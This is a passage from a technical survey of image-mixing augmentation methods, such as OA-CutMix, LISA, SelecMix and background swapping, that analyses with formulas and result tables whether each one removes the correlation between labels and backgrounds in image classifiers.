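Object-Aware CutMix (OA-CutMix), by Nauen and colleagues, leaves the CutMix image unchanged and sets the label from object outlines, which SAM3 draws before training starts. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be masks that equal 1 on each object and 0 elsewhere, and let $M$ be 0 inside the pasted box and 1 outside. The visible object pixels from the two images are

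$$f_A=\sum M\odot m_A,\qquad f_B=\sum(1-M)\odot m_B,$$

and the first image's label weight is

$$\lambda_{\text{oa}}=\frac{f_A}{f_A+f_B}.$$

This is the *absolute* mode. The *relative* mode first divides each count by that object's full size, so that a large object does not dominate a small one.

In the earlier worked example, the box covers 3,960 of the landbird's 12,544 pixels and leaves 8,584 visible. Suppose the waterbird is smaller, with 4,000 pixels, and 1,000 of them fall inside the box. The landbird's label weight is then

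- 0.78 under CutMix, from the area of the box;
- $8{,}584/(8{,}584+1{,}000)\approx0.90$ in absolute mode;
- $0.684/(0.684+0.25)\approx0.73$ in relative mode.

If the box contained only lake, $f_B$ would be zero and the lake would earn no label weight in either mode. The label would be entirely "landbird", which contradicts the colour rule even if both source pictures are bias-aligned. (The formula is undefined when neither object is visible, a case that SnapMix's weights can handle.)

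OA-CutMix weakens the correlation between the label and the background but doesn't remove it. In the central-bird example, averaged over CutMix's boxes, the label's correlation with the background falls from 0.89 to 0.81, while its correlation with the visible bird area rises from 0.94 to 1.00. The background still predicts the label because a box that covers much of the bird usually covers much of the surrounding background too. Each bird therefore still tends to appear with its own background, and no step in the method makes the two independent.

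Nauen and colleagues tested accuracy on six ordinary datasets, but none of their experiments changed the correlation between objects and backgrounds. They point out that object outlines, unlike activation maps, do not depend on this correlation. Their point is about how the labels are made, and a network trained on those labels could still learn to use the background as a shortcut.

| Average accuracy (results from Nauen and colleagues) | Small transformers, from scratch | ResNets, from scratch |
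|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 61.7% | 72.1% |
| CutMix | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Attentive CutMix | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| PuzzleMix | 72.9% | 76.2% |
| OA-CutMix, relative mode | 75.9% | 76.3% |

OA-CutMix had the highest average for both kinds of network, and it improved on CutMix most for small objects. PuzzleMix nearly matched OA-CutMix on ResNets but took about 300 times as long to mix a batch.

The results for fine-tuning pretrained networks are harder to interpret. OA-CutMix in absolute mode averaged 85.9%, CutMix 74.5% and mixup 85.4%. The CutMix average is low largely because ResNet-50 scored 49.6% on CUB with CutMix, though it scored 9.4% without mixing. Huang and colleagues got more than 85% on CUB both with CutMix and without mixing, using the same kind of network, so the training settings probably account for much of the apparent gain.

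A test with deliberately wrong outlines also raises doubts about why the method works. On Tiny ImageNet, DeiT-S scored 58.9% with CutMix and 64.9% with OA-CutMix in relative mode. When Nauen and colleagues replaced each image's outline with one from an image of another class, the score was still 62.5%. More than half of the gain did not require knowing where the object was in that image. Shuffled outlines may still help because objects tend to be near the centre. Higher accuracy is not good evidence that the network relies less on backgrounds.

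### Expected effects on a background shortcut

In the table, "measured" marks results from experiments that changed the relation between object and background. "Inferred" marks results from the calculations above, which describe the training data and do not predict how a particular network will behave. All the methods pair images at random.

| Method | Image rule | Label rule | Extra information | Effect on a background shortcut |
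|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | Paste a rectangle | Area | None | Measured: much stronger on UrbanCars, small changes on natural photographs |
| mixup | Blend all pixels | Blending weight | None | Measured: slightly weaker on UrbanCars, mixed results on natural photographs |
| Manifold mixup | Blend hidden features | Blending weight | None | Inferred: correlation unchanged |
| FMix | Paste irregular blobs | Area | None | Inferred: correlation unchanged |
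| ResizeMix | Paste a shrunken whole image | Area | None | Inferred: correlation unchanged, fewer ghost labels for the pasted image |
| SaliencyMix | Paste a salient patch | Area | Label-free saliency detector | Inferred: correlation nearly unchanged |
| Attentive CutMix | Paste the six most active cells | Area, always 6/49 for the source | Pretrained network | Inferred: correlation nearly unchanged |
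| PuzzleMix | Choose and move salient cells | Average mask value | Gradients of the network in training | Inferred: little benefit, and a biased network may favour backgrounds |
| SnapMix | Paste a resized box | Share of activation map | Classifier's activation maps | Inferred: weaker if the maps mark objects, reinforced if they mark backgrounds |
| TokenMix | Exchange scattered blocks | Share of activation map | Pretrained teacher | Inferred: depends on the teacher's maps |
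| OA-CutMix | Paste a rectangle | Visible object share | Object outlines | Inferred: correlation weaker but still present |

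## Mixing that breaks the correlation: chosen pairs and swapped backgrounds

CutMix and its relatives preserve the background shortcut because they pair images at random and move labels along with backgrounds. Changing either of these steps can remove the correlation. Some methods choose pairs in which the label and background don't match, which requires training images that already break the correlation. Others cut along the object's outline and use only the object's label, which requires the object's location.

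### Pairs that share a label or a background

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced LISA, which blends images as mixup does but picks each partner by its label and attribute. For each batch, LISA chooses at random between two kinds of pair:

- **Intra-label** pairs have the same label and different attributes, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land.
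- **Intra-domain** pairs have the same attribute and different labels, such as a waterbird on water and a landbird on water.

In the blue-and-green bird pictures, every intra-label pair has one blue background and one green. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the first image, which comes from the batch. The blue share $\tilde A$ of the mixed picture is $\lambda$ if the first image is blue and $1-\lambda$ if it is green. If $\lambda$ is symmetric, meaning that $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ have the same distribution, then

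$$E[\tilde A \mid \text{waterbird}] = 0.95\,E[\lambda] + 0.05\,E[1-\lambda] = 0.5,$$

$$E[\tilde A \mid \text{landbird}] = 0.05\,E[\lambda] + 0.95\,E[1-\lambda] = 0.5 .$$

The full distribution of the blue share is also the same for both birds, so the label can't be predicted from the colour. In an intra-domain pair, the background is entirely blue or entirely green and the "waterbird" weight is $\lambda$ or $1-\lambda$, so the labels have the same distribution for both colours. In both cases the correlation between label and colour falls from 0.90 to 0, and the label still matches the birds' shares of the mix.

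The symmetry matters if CutMix replaces mixup, as Yao and colleagues suggest for images. Because CutMix clips its boxes, the image that receives the patch keeps 68% of its area on average. If the batch image always receives the patch, the blue share averages 66% for waterbirds and 34% for landbirds, and the correlation is still 0.62. Choosing at random which of the two images receives the patch would reduce the correlation to 0.

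The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In the coloured digits, 80% of the images in each class have the same colour. CivilComments contains online comments that a text classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic. Upweighting gives small groups more weight in the loss, without mixing examples.

| Training (results from Yao and colleagues) | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
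|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

On Waterbirds, LISA beat standard training by 25.5 points but beat upweighting by only 1.2. Most of the gain therefore comes from balancing the data with group labels, which doesn't require mixing. Mixing added more on the other datasets, between 3 and 7 points.

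Choosing pairs by attribute helps only when the attribute and label are strongly correlated. On three datasets where the correlation was weak, Yao and colleagues got the best results by mixing any two images with the same label.

LISA needs an attribute label for every training image, and every pair it forms contains one bias-conflicting image. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land are the only intra-label partners for the 1,057 waterbirds on water, so each would appear about 19 times per pass through the data. Each would appear about 62 times as an intra-domain partner for the 3,498 landbirds on land. A network could memorise images it sees this often. If the training set has no bias-conflicting images, LISA has no pairs to mix.

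### Finding the pairs without attribute labels

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, replace attribute labels with a second network that they deliberately train to rely on the shortcut. They assume that networks learn the spurious feature before the causal one, because it is easier. The method works as follows:

1. **Train the biased network.** It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and learns to give images with the same label similar embeddings. Early in training it does this with the easiest feature, so images of the same colour end up close together.
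2. **Strengthen the bias.** Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the network matches image $i$ with image $k$ of the same class. The pair contributes $-\hat p_{ik}^{\,q}\log p_{ik}$ to the loss, where $\hat p_{ik}$ equals $p_{ik}$ but counts as a constant when the network updates its weights. Pairs that already look alike count most, so a bias-conflicting image has little influence.
3. **Choose partners.** In half of the batches, each image gets the least similar image with the same label. In the other half, it gets the most similar image with a different label.
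4. **Mix.** The partner always gets the larger share of the blend, and the mixed image takes the partner's label alone.

The partner dominates because it is probably bias-conflicting. If the method always chose a bias-conflicting partner in the blue-and-green pictures, it would reverse the correlation instead of removing it, to −0.78 for same-label pairs and −0.90 for different-label pairs. The reversal would be weaker in practice because partners come from the same batch, and if 0.5% of images are bias-conflicting, a batch of 200 contains only one on average. With ten classes and ten colours, the bias-conflicting images of a class can also have any of nine colours, so no single colour strongly predicts the wrong label.

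Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix on coloured digits and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class usually comes with one kind of image damage, such as blur for dogs. The table gives accuracy on test images without the correlation.

| Bias-conflicting share of training images | Digits, standard | Digits, SelecMix | Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10, SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
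| 0.5% | 35.7% | 70.5% | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 83.6% | 26.1% | 41.9% |
| 2% | 65.4% | 87.0% | 31.0% | 47.7% |
| 5% | 82.1% | 91.6% | 42.0% | 54.0% |

On the digits, the method helped most when bias-conflicting images were rarest, but it still performed much better when they made up 5% of the images than when they made up 0.5%. In one test on Corrupted CIFAR-10, choosing pairs with the biased network gave 43.7% and choosing them with the true attribute labels gave 43.4%, so the method did as well without the labels there. Three simpler ways of measuring similarity gave only 38% to 40%.

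*Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2021) infers the groups by training a network for a limited time and treating the images it gets wrong as the minority. It then blends these with correctly classified images of the same class and keeps the label.

On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 86.7% for a method that repeats the misclassified images without mixing them. Average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 93.0%. In a separate comparison that used the true majority and minority groups, ordinary mixup did not improve worst-group accuracy, and mixing two random images of the same class, which are usually both bias-aligned, did much worse than mixing across the groups.

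The inferred groups were inaccurate. After 40 passes through the data, the network misclassified 268 training images, and only 115 of them were bias-conflicting. If the error rates were similar in both classes, about 77% of the background in an evenly weighted mix would still be the kind that usually appears with its bird, compared with 95% in the original images and 50% for a perfect pair. Yet using the true groups gave a result of 86.1%, no better than using the inferred ones. Difficult images may therefore be useful partners even when their backgrounds are typical for their bird.

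Giannone and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels to decide when to stop the first stage. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy was 72.9% when they stopped after 20 passes, 83.0% after 40 and 82.2% after 60.

### Pasting an object onto another background

Let $m_A$ be a mask that is 1 on the object in image A and 0 elsewhere, and $b_B$ the background of image B with its own object removed. A background swap then gives

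$$\tilde x = m_A \odot x_A + (1-m_A)\odot b_B, \qquad \tilde y = y_A .$$

This resembles the CutMix formula, but the mask follows the object's outline and the label does not depend on B. Suppose every training waterbird is on blue and every landbird is on green. LISA then has no pairs to choose from, but swapping backgrounds can still put a waterbird on green, because waterbirds and green backgrounds both exist in the training set, in separate images. If half of the new backgrounds come from each class, half of the waterbirds end up on blue and half on green.

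AutoBackSwap, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, does this in three steps:

1. **Detector.** One person marked the bird on a 16 by 16 grid in 287 Waterbirds images, which took just over four hours. A small network learned from these to mark the birds in the rest. Two separate thresholds turn its output into masks. One keeps background out of the cut-out bird, and the other keeps pieces of bird out of the background.
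2. **Infilling.** A generative network fills the hole that the bird leaves.
3. **Recombination.** The method rotates, resizes and moves the bird, then pastes it onto a new background. To avoid needing attribute labels, it first picks a class at random and then a background from that class. Because background and class are strongly correlated, this comes close to picking the type of background at random.

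Worst-group accuracy stayed above 92% even without bias-conflicting training images, as the earlier comparison showed. The quality of the filling mattered little, since replacing the generative network with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

The masks mattered more. Accuracy dropped sharply when Roder and Schweighofer trained the detector on labels that marked only the grid cells wholly inside the bird, and it also dropped substantially with a coarser grid of 8 by 8 cells. A mask that is too small cuts off parts of the bird and can leave them in the background image, where they appear with the wrong label. Marking every cell that touched the bird lowered accuracy only slightly, which is a little surprising because such a mask includes a rim of the old background, and the rim's colour alone still predicts the label. On Spurious Vehicles,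 exact outlines raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%.

Background mixup, from *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, needs no hand-drawn masks. It uses a network trained on unlabelled images to map the regions that best distinguish each image from others. The map's values, between 0 and 1, serve as a soft mask. The method makes a background by tiling the largest rectangle of image B that lies outside the object.

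The maps were too imprecise to work well as hard cut-outs. A soft mask fades the image from object to background where the map is uncertain, but leaves some of the old background visible. Exact outlines narrowed the background gap further, to 12.5 points for MoCo v2, compared with 17.2 for soft masks.

### Two methods called BackMix

*BackMix* (Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues, 2024) applies the background swap to ultrasound videos of the heart, which a classifier has to sort by the probe's viewing angle. The scan fills a wedge-shaped sector of the picture, and the area around it contains text and measurements that can reveal the angle. BackMix exchanges this surrounding area between images at random.

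They trained on scans from one medical centre and tested on scans from that centre and from 18 sites in 15 countries. The table also gives the share of a class activation map that fell inside the sector.

| Training (results from Bransby and colleagues) | Accuracy, same centre | Accuracy, other sites | Map inside sector, same centre | Map inside sector, other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.7% | 88.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
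| Surroundings painted black | 96.2% | 89.8% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| CutMix | 97.9% | 89.1% | 70.3% | 73.2% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 85.6% |

CutMix had the highest accuracy at the original centre and the lowest share of the activation map inside the sector. Activation maps are imperfect evidence, but the low share agrees with the Backgrounds Challenge, where CutMix made networks learn more from backgrounds. Swapping the surroundings also worked better than painting them black, probably because the test images still had text around the sector.

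With masks for only 5% of the training images, the method reached 90.8% accuracy at the other sites. Giving the swapped images about twice the weight of the others raised accuracy to 91.4%.

The second method, *BackMix* (2025), is for open-set recognition, where a classifier must also detect images that belong to none of its known classes. It locates the object with class activation maps and pastes background patches from other images around it, keeping the original label. In a test with 10 known and 20 unknown classes, it improved both classification of the known classes and detection of the unknown ones. Cutout, mixup and CutMix also improved accuracy on the known classes, but they did little for detection and sometimes made it worse. *BackMix* attributes this to mixed labels, but that can't be the whole explanation because Cutout doesn't mix labels.

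### Cutting up images with a standard classifier

*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani et al., 2024) gets its masks from an ordinary classifier. It ranks each image's pixels by how much they contribute to the prediction, then covers more and more of the image, starting with the least important pixels. The loss stays low at first, then rises steeply once the covering reaches pixels the prediction depends on. The bend in the loss curve determines the mask $m$.

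The next step combines two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with different labels:

$$\hat x = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j\, b .$$

The method surrounds the important part of $x_i$ with the unimportant part of $x_j$, fills the gaps with the average colour $b$, and gives the combined image the label of $x_i$. It then retrains the classifier's last layer on the original and combined images.

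The part of an image that the classifier relies on most may be the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the standard classifier gave more weight to the bird than to the background. On Dominoes, where each image joins a photograph and a handwritten digit and only the photograph determines the label, the classifier relied more on the digit. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore try both the masks and their inverses, and keep whichever gives the better worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The wrong choice would produce a landbird on water labelled "waterbird", which directly teaches the classifier the shortcut. Even with the right choice, the masks are reliable only for images on which the classifier has a low loss, so the method combines only those images.

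Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes. Making the combined images requires no bias-conflicting source images, but the validation set must include examples from every group, with group labels.

### A label for each patch

*PatchMix Augmentation to Identify Causal Features in Few-shot Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for few-shot learning, in which a network has to recognise new classes from one or a few examples each. PatchMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, as CutMix does, but assigns labels by position. The network classifies each position in a coarse grid over the image. Positions inside the pasted box take the full label of the pasted image, and those outside it take the full label of the receiving image.

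Xu and colleagues use a causal graph to argue that PatchMix works and CutMix does not. In their graph, the class label and the non-causal features $Z$ both influence which images enter the training set, so within that set $Z$ is correlated with the causal features $S$, which are associated with the label. They argue that PatchMix breaks this correlation by randomly combining $S$ and $Z$ from different images. Their first theorem states that a network that perfectly fits the PatchMix data will almost never base its representation on $Z$. Their second states that a network that perfectly fits CutMix data must use $Z$, because the soft label depends on features of both images.

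The argument holds for a patch that shows part of an object. A piece of waterbird surrounded by forest keeps the label "waterbird", so the network learns to ignore the surroundings. But a patch of plain blue from a waterbird picture also gets the full label "waterbird". At every position, colour and label still come from the same source picture, so their correlation stays at 0.90 in the blue-and-green example. The proof assumes that a patch's causal features alone determine its correct label, but a patch of plain background has no causal features.

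Xu and colleagues report better accuracy on several few-shot benchmarks. These benchmarks test on new classes, so links between class and background learned in training help little, but none of them controls the strength of a spurious correlation.

### Removing the object and generating new images

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, combine altered backgrounds with images that have no object. For each training image of class $y$, they make a *factual* image, which keeps the object and changes the background, and a *counterfactual* image, in which a generative network paints over the object. The counterfactual image gets the label "not $y$", with the loss

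$$-\log\big(1-p(y \mid x_{\text{counterfactual}})\big).$$

A lake without its waterbird thus becomes evidence against "waterbird". Choe and colleagues had suggested much the same remedy for ducks.

The two kinds of image had different effects on Waterbirds:

| Training (results from Chang and colleagues) | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Factual images, random backgrounds | 98.4% | 80.7% |
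| Counterfactual images | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Counterfactual images helped more on swapped backgrounds but lowered accuracy on the usual ones. With only two classes, "not waterbird" means "landbird", so training on these images teaches the network to associate empty water with landbirds rather than to ignore the background. This may explain the lower accuracy.

Diffusion models can generate whole new pictures, as in the digit experiments of Reddy and colleagues. The 2026 paper *SAGE* does this without group labels. It clusters similar-looking images within each class and adds a new word for each cluster to the vocabulary of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It then generates extra images for the rare clusters, trains a classifier on real and generated images, and retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

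Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.2% to 89.5%. The extra training images accounted for only 4.3 points of this gain, and the rest came with retraining the last layer. Images generated from the class name alone lowered accuracy to 70.5%, so adding images does not help unless they show rare combinations. The method can learn to generate such combinations only if the data already contains some. Two of its Waterbirds clusters with unusual backgrounds contained 25 images each.

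### When a background swap does not help

Swapping backgrounds can't remove an attribute that belongs to the object. If most labradors in a collection are yellow, most will still be yellow after the swap, and a red 7 will still be red. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues distinguish spurious *parts* of an image, such as the background, from spurious *attributes* of the object, and designed their method for spurious parts. On CelebA, where the volume of a person's hair correlates with the label for hair colour, their method's worst-group accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. Mixing chosen pairs does not have this limit, since LISA can blend a red 7 with a green 7 if the collection contains one.

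A background can also carry useful information. Suppose a bird is so blurred that its shape makes "waterbird" only four times as likely as "landbird". In the example data, a blue background multiplies these odds by 19, which raises the probability of "waterbird" from 80% to almost 99%. If the link between birds and backgrounds also holds where people use the classifier, ignoring the background discards useful information. Bransby and colleagues give this as the reason the ultrasound classifier lost 0.8 points at its original centre. The loss is worth accepting only if the correlation is likely to change.

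### Knowing what is spurious

All these methods depend on deciding which feature is spurious, which is impossible from the training images alone. If every waterbird is on water, the labels fit "name the bird" and "name the background" equally well. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the biased features from such data is ill-defined without further assumptions. Someone who already knows which feature is spurious could also collect better pictures, so the methods might seem unnecessary.

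The methods differ in how much information they require and how hard that information is to obtain. The last column of the table follows from how each method constructs its images.

| Method | What it needs besides class labels | Can it work without bias-conflicting training images? |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | Attribute labels for all training images | No |
| SelecMix | A spurious feature that is easier to learn than the causal one | No |
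| Just Mix Once | The same, and group labels for a validation set | No |
| AutoBackSwap | Object positions in a few hundred images | Yes |
| BackMix for ultrasound | Masks for some of the images | Yes |
| Background mixup | Objects that stand out from other images | Yes |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Group labels for a validation set | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues' method | Object outlines or boxes | Yes |
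| SAGE | Pretrained networks, and clusters that reflect the spurious feature | No |

SelecMix and Just Mix Once don't need the spurious feature to be specified, because they assume that networks learn it first. This is often true of colour, but not guaranteed. If the causal feature were easier to learn, the biased network would group images by that feature, and the chosen pairs would no longer counteract the shortcut. The clusters in *SAGE* may likewise reflect pose or lighting. Such clusters do less harm, because the method keeps all the real images and only adds to the rare clusters.

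Background swaps require less prior knowledge of the spurious features. Chang and colleagues point out that when the causal and spurious features occupy different parts of the image, a mask of the object is enough, and the user doesn't have to identify the spurious features. A swap that removes water as a cue also removes a photographer's signature or a hospital's metal token, as long as these lie outside the mask. They accept that the user must know the spurious feature in advance if it is a colour or texture on the object itself.

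Even making a mask requires deciding what counts as the object. The maps that background mixup uses often mark a branch along with the bird, and if the branch stays with the bird, a model can still use it as a shortcut.
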